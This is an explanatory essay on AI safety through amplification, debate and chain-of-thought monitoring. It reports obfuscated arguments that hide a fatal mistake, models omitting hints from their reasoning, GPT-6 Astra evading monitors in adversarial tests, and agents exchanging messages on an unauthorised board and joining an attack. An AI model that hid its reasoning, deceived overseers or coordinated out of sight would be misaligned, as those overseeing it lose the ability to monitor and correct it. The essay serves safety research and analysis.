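Before language models were good enough for such experiments, Ought tested decomposition with people. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described one series of trials in a talk about delegating questions whose answers are hard to check. Two participants read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One tried to answer questions about it honestly, while the other tried to trick a judge, who had not read the article, into choosing a plausible but wrong answer.

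There were two answers to whether the project could have worked. One attributed its failure to fundamental problems with the approach, and the other to opposition from military commanders. The judge could not tell directly which was right, but could ask for the best argument on one side, then whether a claim in that argument was true. The question eventually narrowed to whether the makers of a television programme, who had built a small boat from the material, doubted that it would work at full size. The judge could settle that from two short quotations. At the time of the talk, Stuhlmüller did not know which questions, if any, the method would work reliably for.

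In another series of trials, run as a relay, each programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed it to the next person with written notes. The results were disappointing, as one researcher had predicted. He had guessed that a problem he could solve alone in about five hours would take more than 250 hours of other people's time, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, because its solution should take less than ten minutes to explain. Even then, he thought the fifth person might ignore the notes, work out the answer and explain it to those who followed. Ought later put its effort into the research assistant Elicit. About 1,500 people a month were using it by the end of 2021, which shows that the approach was useful to them, but not that it could beat a capable person with more time.

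John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that such failures should surprise nobody. He accepted that some problems split well, as when an assembly line divides up the making of a car or competitive markets divide production among firms that know little about one another. But anyone relying on decomposition to make advanced AI safe needs nearly every part of that problem to split, along with the parts of those parts, and a single part that doesn't could make the plan fail. As evidence, Wentworth pointed to large bureaucracies. Most people in them are decent and want to help, yet he saw no sign that bureaucracies get better at solving problems as they grow, and if anything, they seem to get worse.

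An engineer who shared this view said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that in his experience they have to explain things to one another constantly, until each understands most of the project. The best answer to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, which nobody who sees only the laser's specification will think of. A problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the users wanted something else. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

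Several people replied that groups of AI models differ from bureaucracies. Copies of one model needn't compete for promotion or hide information from one another. Developers can also work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each new employee. Wentworth found the second point convincing, but thought that a plan relying on it should make it central and test it on people first. He found the argument about competing interests less convincing. Even in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, he had seen plenty of coordination problems, because it is hard to find out who knows what and whose work caused a failure.

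Others appealed to scale. If every agent can ask two subquestions and developers repeat the amplification scheme 100 times, the final model approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, far larger than any that has existed. Wentworth replied that nobody had given a reason to expect a huge bureaucracy to escape the problems of a large one. Another argument for amplification was that the first groups needn't solve hard problems, as long as each trains a slightly better model. That lowers the demand on each round, but each round still needs a way to split the work that improves on the last model. Both sides agreed that small groups can outdo individuals. Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone, though he doubted that the team would use very many copies.

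The parts no longer have to be as small as a ten-minute turn. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens in one call, so a model can often work with a whole subproblem at once. In Sumner's port of Bun, each copy of Claude translated an entire file. The difficulty the engineer described still appeared when the files were combined, but the compiler located the errors and a test suite checked whether the whole program worked. Research and design often have no equivalent of a compiler, so mismatches between the parts are harder to find.

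### Composed systems and the models that followed

Public benchmarks seem to offer a more direct comparison between systems that people assembled from existing models and the models that came soon afterwards. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In early 2026, a system that Johan Land built from existing commercial models scored 72.9 per cent. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so it is not simply a single call to a better model. The nine-day gap is therefore at most weak evidence that a scaffold is worth only a few days of progress.

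The gap is even larger on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48 per cent in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between those dates, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are for different versions of it. The systems also came from different companies and were four months apart.

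ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested Astra on the same day with two harnesses (scaffolds). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text that the model has in view. The model was the same, so the difference came from the harness. But a harness can manage context without decomposing the task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats recursive calls as one of several rules for choosing what a model reads at each step. Other rules keep only the most recent text, retrieve relevant passages or condense what came before, none of which requires dividing the task among separate calls.

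The training of the underlying models makes all three comparisons harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, so a system like Land's starts with abilities that came partly from the kind of training Christiano hoped to limit. A better test would start with a model that had never learned from outcomes, then change only how the work was divided. Kim and colleagues varied the division of work under controlled conditions, but they used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 mini are closer to the weak models in Christiano's plan, but the experiments with them used word lists and a puzzle whose solution was already known.

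## Does trust in the parts carry over to the whole?

A group of weak models can outperform its members and still be less trustworthy than any of them. Christiano's induction assumes that this doesn't happen in any round. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long challenge to that assumption, and Christiano answered it point by point.

### When nobody sees the whole

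Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese, and people outside take him for a fluent speaker. If someone asks what he would like for dinner, the rules determine which dish he names, whatever his own taste. Yudkowsky thought that, similarly, kind people who each carry out a few steps of a huge calculation can't steer it towards kind results if they don't understand what it is calculating.

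Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each work for one day and pass questions along, with nobody holding the overall picture. Yudkowsky asked how such a system would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, if each member arrived knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He could imagine this only if the members were mechanically running a cleverer program that none of them understood. They then could not tell whether the program was using its invention for good or ill.

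Christiano accepted that trustworthy members can end up running an untrustworthy program, but replied that his argument didn't assume that good parts always make a good whole. In his view, danger comes from something in the system searching hard for results that nobody wants. He therefore thought developers should start with weak agents that do no such searching, and combine them only in ways that add none. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Researchers have since run experiments on splitting tasks, but these mostly measured whether the answers were right, so they give little evidence about whether anyone would approve of how a system reached them.

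A composed system can go wrong even on a simple task. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. The agent has three subtasks: asking a guest which restaurants they like, finding one that suits everyone, and reserving a table. Done in that order, they produce one reservation. But the agent could also reserve a table each time a guest names a restaurant and look for the overlap afterwards. If four guests name five restaurants each, it makes 20 reservations for one dinner, even though each subtask is harmless.

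Mai and colleagues propose training a powerful planner to split tasks so that a human-level model can solve and judge each part. The planner's reward is the sum of those judgements plus a score from a program that checks the complete solution. This reward could miss the problem in the restaurant example. Both plans use the same three subtasks, and if everyone likes one of the restaurants, both end with a table there, so a checker that only confirmed the table would score them equally.

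The scheme therefore relies on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that if a planner learns to produce acceptable parts, it will also combine them acceptably. They expect this to hold to some extent, because models seem able to pick up the intention behind imperfect feedback, but they report no experiment. They suggest testing it on risky professional tasks, with non-experts giving feedback on the parts. They also suggest having the human-level model judge a summary of the whole plan, and limiting how the planner may combine parts. In the restaurant example, a ban on nested loops could have prevented the extra bookings.

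Agents may also connect in ways that no developer designed. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. In the induction, a group consists only of copies and the readable steps between them, so it doesn't cover agents that find other ways to communicate.

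### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

Bad behaviour accumulates as ordinary errors do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out that if each copy misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, a job that needs ten good decisions fails 9.6 per cent of the time. Repeated distillation soon makes failure normal. In 2016 Christiano proposed a countermeasure called reliability amplification. For each decision, three copies discuss what to do and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

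Voting is harder here than on a puzzle with one correct move, because there may be many good actions and a bad copy may be trying to get its own proposal chosen. If the two sound copies can't tell good proposals from bad, the system picks the bad one a third of the time and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. If they can always tell, the rate falls to 0.03 per cent, as with majority voting. A series of ten such decisions then fails 0.3 per cent of the time, so the group is more reliable than a single copy. But if the sound copies let the bad proposal through one time in ten, a series of ten fails about 3 per cent of the time, and each round makes the system less reliable.

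The copies also need to be about equally clever, since a much smarter bad copy could propose harm too subtle for the others to notice. Discussion among the copies takes time, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

Christiano thought training by reward had some of this protection built in. If an overseer gives a wrong score at random 1 per cent of the time, a terrible action still has a very low expected score, so the new model learns to avoid it. This protection doesn't help if the model can predict when the overseer will be wrong. One researcher set out to measure whether amplification and distillation raise or lower an overseer's failure rate, but left the field in 2020 before finishing the project.

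Voting doesn't help with inputs that fool every copy at once. To make such inputs harder to find, a goal he called security amplification, Christiano proposed that no copy should read the whole input. Suppose that a copy fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If one copy handles each word and others work with descriptions of what the words mean, an attacker can't just send the phrase, but has to trick the group into producing it. Christiano hoped that the same method would protect the group from arguments that are more persuasive than they should be. He later added that the method could not work on its own. Yudkowsky's objection also exposes a drawback, which is that a copy that never sees the full input is badly placed to notice that the group is doing something objectionable.

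The attacker may be the model that the group is training. Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than its overseers to "hack" them if training rewarded it for their approval. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) extends this worry to any scheme in which helper models train or check a main model. It rates the risk that the main model exploits its helpers as high for debate and for training on a learned reward, but low to medium for imitation, which gives the model little incentive to exploit them. For distillation, Christiano prefers process-based reward to imitation. Process-based reward is closer to the high-risk schemes in this respect, because the new model gains by scoring well.

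### A mistake that nobody can find

An honest, alert overseer can also be unable to recognise bad work. Barnes and Christiano found this in *Debate update* (2020) when they tested debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In their tests, people played the AI systems' roles as well. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate.

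Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose that a dishonest debater claims that 4,331 is a prime number. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no greater than its square root, here about 65.8, so the debater only has to argue that no number from 2 to 65 divides it. The debater splits this claim in two, then splits whichever half the opponent questions. In fact, 4,331 is 61 × 71, so an opponent who knew where to look would take this path:

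| Range in dispute | The debater claims there is no factor in | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 65 | 2 to 33, and 34 to 65 | 34 to 65 |
| 34 to 65 | 34 to 49, and 50 to 65 | 50 to 65 |
| 50 to 65 | 50 to 57, and 58 to 65 | 58 to 65 |
| 58 to 65 | 58 to 61, and 62 to 65 | 58 to 61 |
| 58 to 61 | 58 to 59, and 60 to 61 | 60 to 61 |
| 60 to 61 | 60, and 61 | 61 |

Only six of the 126 smaller claims in the full tree are false. An opponent who guesses at every split has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching 61. With a number this small, anyone with a calculator could try all the candidates. But nobody knows a practical way to factor the 617-digit number RSA-2048, even though a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Both debaters can therefore know that the argument is wrong without being able to name a wrong step.

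An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. The opponent of a long, correct proof can claim that it contains a hard-to-find mistake. Every step the judge checks is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect factoring to fool anyone, since a judge could learn to reject arguments of that form. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string.

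In their method, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process, without needing to know where the mistake is.

Barnes and Christiano thought this might seriously limit both debate and amplification. In amplification, each copy could truthfully report that it had found nothing wrong with its part. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single mistake, or if its conclusion would still hold despite several mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind to support them.

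### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that part. At the end, a person checks one small claim. Alice gets an opening reward that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer. After that, she gains only by correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities, in proportion to the size of the errors.

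Suppose that Alice claims a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 64 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, but she has no better idea than Bob which range contains one. Bob forecasts that exactly one of the 64 claims is false, so he gives each a 63/64 chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's figure is too low by only 1/64. She therefore gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the factor.

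But a dishonest Bob could make the same forecast about a correct argument with 64 steps. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments. In a stable argument, if each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 64 of its steps to be right, ρ is 64.

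Alice must also be able to answer every question that comes up in her own argument. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against false claims is an average over many questions, so Alice may still succeed with some of them. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

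*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part to pursue. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or misreported, so one random check has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error changes the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

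This can save a lot of checking. An argument with 99 parts at each of three levels has 970,299 small claims at the bottom, but when ρ is 4, one descent through the levels catches a lie at least one time in 64. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions needs on the order of ρ to the power d questions to find a mistake, where d is the number of levels. When a single wrong step would defeat the argument, that is about as many questions as there are steps. Long proofs are often like this, and so is the claim that a program has no security flaws.

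Barnes admired the formal work on prover-estimator debate, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes had been asking how to recognise the honest ones. One of the protocol's designers acknowledged that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice might make arguments that Bob can't defend against. In the induction, the model under training may have learned things that its overseer doesn't know, so this condition could fail when the overseer most needs it.

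### What the new model learns

Even a perfect overseer can only judge what the new model does in training. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may still behave differently from the group it learned from. Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But exact copying is harder than doing the job well. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't distinguish from the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku than one that beats him.

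Developers would therefore have to settle for approximate copies, and Yudkowsky thought that the safety of these copies depended on how they differed from the original. A copy that was identical to Christiano except for being slightly less clever would probably be safe. One that merely passed every test might differ in any way that the tests couldn't detect. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running it shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals.

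Christiano agreed that imitation alone couldn't solve this. He wanted a smarter overseer that could see enough of the new model's workings to tell what an action was for, perhaps because the two shared some of their weights. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a model was most likely to behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

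The induction also needs a trustworthy model to start from. Buck Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would object even to this first step, because training the first model, though it would not be very intelligent, would require a powerful learning algorithm that might already produce something inside the model with its own aims.

### The model inside a readable agent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on agents that keep their goals and plans in files people can read. Yum objected in 2024 that aligning such agents would also make them more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but answered that the original claim was about people losing control of AI.

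A commenter on their work doubted that the files would remain a good guide to what an agent was doing. Developers might make agents powerful by training the model inside with reinforcement learning, which could lead to plans as unexpected as AlphaGo's strangest moves. Or they might use a larger model that did the dangerous planning inside the network and wrote down whatever people expected to read.

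One of the two authors repeated that the model wouldn't know it was controlling an agent and would have nowhere to hide a plan. GPT-4, for instance, answers hundreds of thousands of people and retains nothing from one prompt to the next.

The commenter thought the model would be able to tell from the prompt that it was part of an agent. A long prompt in the model's own style, listing the ideas it would have tried first and why each had failed, strongly suggests that a program is calling the model in a loop. The model also wouldn't need to store its plan. If a situation leads it to form a certain plan, it can choose actions that lead to another situation in which the next call will form much the same plan.

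The commenter conceded that a model could probably store information only where people can see it if nobody had trained it as an agent and its weights stayed fixed. But developers would have to choose such a model deliberately and accept much worse performance. Moonshot trains Kimi's main agent on the results of its own delegation, so the agent's underlying model doesn't meet the first condition.

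Another reader recalled how much effort Christiano had put into protecting the base model from attack, and asked whether language agents needed the same protection. The answer was that information security is valuable whatever the design. That does not address what happens when an agent reads a sentence that reliably makes its model misbehave.

Someone else suggested building the agent from several models that each do one simple task. The original critic doubted that this could lead to superintelligence without an optimisation process steering the whole. If the agent made a million calls before answering, people might understand each call and still not understand what the agent was doing.

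## Does the written reasoning show what the system is doing?

People can follow an agent's calls, however many it makes, only if the text reflects how the model reached its answers. It may not do so if the model can work out an answer without writing anything and fills in the reasoning afterwards. Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may omit something that affected the answer.

Christiano's route needs the writing to be both necessary and faithful. If a model can do a lot of work inside one call without writing, it can work out part of a plan without any overseer seeing it. If the writing leaves out what mattered, an overseer who relies on written justifications will reward some steps for the wrong reasons, and the next model will learn from those rewards. Decomposition limits what can pass unseen from one call to the next, but it doesn't make what happens inside each call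 any easier to see.

### Planting hints and altering the reasoning

Nobody can look up what produced a model's answer, so researchers change the question or the written reasoning and see how the model responds. They may add a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B and argues for it without mentioning the remark, its reasoning is unfaithful. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that text.

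In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias. That same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning and found that the models often gave the same answer anyway. Both results came from chatbots that predated large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought.

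In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic then tested whether decomposition would help. They compared three ways of answering questions such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one call. In the third, separate calls answered subquestions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is, and a final call received the original question with those answers. The model, a close relative of Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

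| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Cutting the reasoning short also affected the answer about twice as much with separate calls as with chain of thought. Separate calls were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought under normal conditions, but 7.9 points more accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. The calls that answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion, so it could not directly bias them. When the subquestions were written within one call, the suggestion reduced accuracy more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. The protection against bias therefore came from withholding context, which Wentworth and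 others blame for decomposition's failures on hard problems.

Planting a mistake tests faithfulness less directly than planting a hint. The model continued reasoning from the mistake, so a model that noticed and corrected it would look less faithful than one that carried it through to the answer. The questions were also fairly easy. The model got 72.8 per cent of them right with no written reasoning and no worked examples, so it didn't need to write out its reasoning for most of them.

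### Reasoning models leave things out too

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) tested models that learn to reason at length by reinforcement learning, whose written reasoning might be expected to be more revealing because they depend more on it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint about the answer, it mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote a false justification for the answer and didn't mention the hint.

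Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to work out C properly, and that working would be a sound reason to accept C. A reader can check the answer from the working alone, but needs to know about the hint to judge whether the model can be swayed.

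Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that such failures instead came from tasks a model could do without writing, so that the text was a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. They expected the text to be informative on tasks that needed written reasoning, and their own experiments supported this.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They chose hard problems and counted a written chain of thought as necessary only if the model gave the target answer less than 1 per cent of the time without one. Then they removed single facts from the question and measured how often the answer changed.

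Suppose a model diagnoses a disease correctly in 50 per cent of its attempts when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40 per cent when it doesn't. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the patient's sex is at least

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20.

If the reasoning mentions sex as a factor in only 1 per cent of the correct answers, it discloses the influence at most one time in twenty. In the real experiment, sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers on a difficult diagnosis task, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never mentioned these influences, although the models could not have reached those answers without writing out their reasoning.

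Bürger and colleagues explain this by noting that written reasoning can be necessary for a model's answer without being necessary for every factor that influences it. For example, a model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing to reach a diagnosis, but then take account of the patient's age in a single unwritten step. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the process being monitored itself takes many consecutive steps, and think it very likely that Emmons's successful experiments monitored processes of this kind.

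If they are right, a long plan to deceive an overseer is much more likely to appear in the written reasoning than a slight bias in judgement. That is reassuring about the most dramatic failures. But Christiano's scheme uses models as judges, and a judge can consistently favour one kind of answer without planning to. Even if that bias never appears in writing, the overseer's scores would still pass it on to the next model.

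### How much a model can do without writing

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that the number of layers each word passes through, perhaps 100 in a leading system, limits how much a model can compute for that word. A problem that needs more processing takes several passes, and the model usually carries its intermediate results from one pass to the next in writing. Suppose a calculation takes 250 layers in sequence. A 100-layer model needs three passes and has to write something after each of the first two, and people can read what it writes.

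A looped transformer removes some of that need by sending its internal result back through the same layers before it produces a word. Three passes give it 300 layers of processing, so it can finish the calculation without writing anything down. A German team tested the idea on a tiny model of about 200 million parameters. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports that, with up to three loops, the model scored 22 per cent higher in mathematics than the same model without loops, and 6.4 per cent higher than an ordinary model that had three times as many layers and used the same amount of computation. Loops barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store rather than compute.

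Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. There are few estimates of how much Astra can calculate between written steps. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, puts it at about 30 minutes of human calculation "by some measures", but the opinion column doesn't name those measures, so the number is at best a rough indication.

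Models also do more without writing when they simply get better at predicting text. Developers measure prediction by perplexity, which for a text of N words (strictly, tokens) is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training can later do more without a chain of thought. The correlation is strong, and it matters for this debate because perplexity is already low or high before any reinforcement learning begins.

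### From high scores to a warning

Researchers now use the term *monitorability* for how well someone can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. The 2025 joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* said that the opportunity to read models' reasoning was fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect that opportunity. At the time, this was mostly a warning about the future.

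In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). In these early measurements, several leading models scored high on both. But the diagnosis experiment shows that coverage can miss influences on the output. A chain of thought could contain a complete argument for the right diagnosis and still omit that the patient's sex was the deciding factor. Emmons and colleagues describe their measure as a complement to tests in which models try to be evasive.

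OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports from the company's own tests that watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and clears 80 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

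Another reassuring result came in March 2026, when researchers from OpenAI and several universities tested whether models can control their reasoning on request. They might tell a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Most models complied less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 noted that it had used it, then used it four more times. A model with so little control would struggle to keep its reasoning from revealing something it was meant to hide. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* concludes that this lack of control is a good thing.

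Six months later, on the same kind of test with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The figures come from Astra's system card, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Astra's shorter reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation, because its text usually revealed less than Sol's even when the two models wrote about the same amount.

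Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November finding that Astra's successor was better at this in some tests. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

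OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A model can both behave better and be harder to read. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, a model whose reasoning revealed less would also have received fewer flags, so the improvement is hard to judge from the flag count alone.

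The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which independently tests leading models before release, sees the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security exercise by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only a log of the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning helped a monitor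 catch what the actions alone did not reveal. The AISI result is still a concern for a scheme in which each model oversees its successor, because the overseer would be reading persuasive written justifications.

### Is training on results the cause?

Habryka had expected end-to-end training to make written reasoning less faithful, and Astra's results fit the direction of his forecast. But the results are only weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed its pre-training data, the way it grades answers during reinforcement learning, and reportedly the architecture, and comparing Astra with Sol can't separate the effects of these changes.

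There is also no obvious reason for outcome-based reward by itself to make a model hide things. It allows private shorthand, like the mixture of languages in R1-Zero's reasoning, but it doesn't reward the model for leaving out something a monitor would object to. A model that needs many written steps to solve a problem may even write more informatively as it learns to use them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a side effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

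The best evidence comes from comparing the same model at different points in its training, which keeps the starting model and architecture fixed. The March 2026 study did this and found that models' control over their own reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten as reinforcement learning on checkable answers went on. It also found that larger models had more control than smaller ones. On this evidence, outcome-based training made it harder for a model to keep things out of its reasoning, and the growing size of models was the bigger concern.

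OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both *increase* a model's control over its chain of thought. This and the March result can both be true, because reinforcement learning covers many kinds of task and reward, and some may teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning while others don't. But the March result is no longer a good reason to think that more reinforcement learning is harmless.

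The November study also found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes let models do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, which is consistent with Inc. Russia's report that models with more control over their reasoning did not always do better in tests of evading a monitor.

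Models have less need to write out their reasoning when they get better at prediction or use looped architectures. Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning also makes the written reasoning less faithful. No published comparison has trained two otherwise identical models to equal ability, one on results and the other on judgements of its steps. Such a comparison could change my view, but for now I think there is stronger evidence that growing ability, rather than reinforcement learning, makes written reasoning a poorer guide to what the system is doing.

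A developer who gave up outcome-based reward and trained only by imitation would still lose some readability with each better base model, because the model would do more inside each call. Keeping the models small avoids more of this problem. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. This supports Christiano's preference for smaller models, though needing more computing power is the kind of competitive disadvantage he worried about.

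Under process-based reward, an overseer who scores a model's reasoning teaches it to write reasoning that scores well, which may not be the reasoning it uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that process supervision may require developers to train the chain of thought and could make it harder to monitor, though it allows that the method may prove worthwhile anyway. An overseer could avoid some of this problem by scoring only the proposed action, but would then have less information to judge by.

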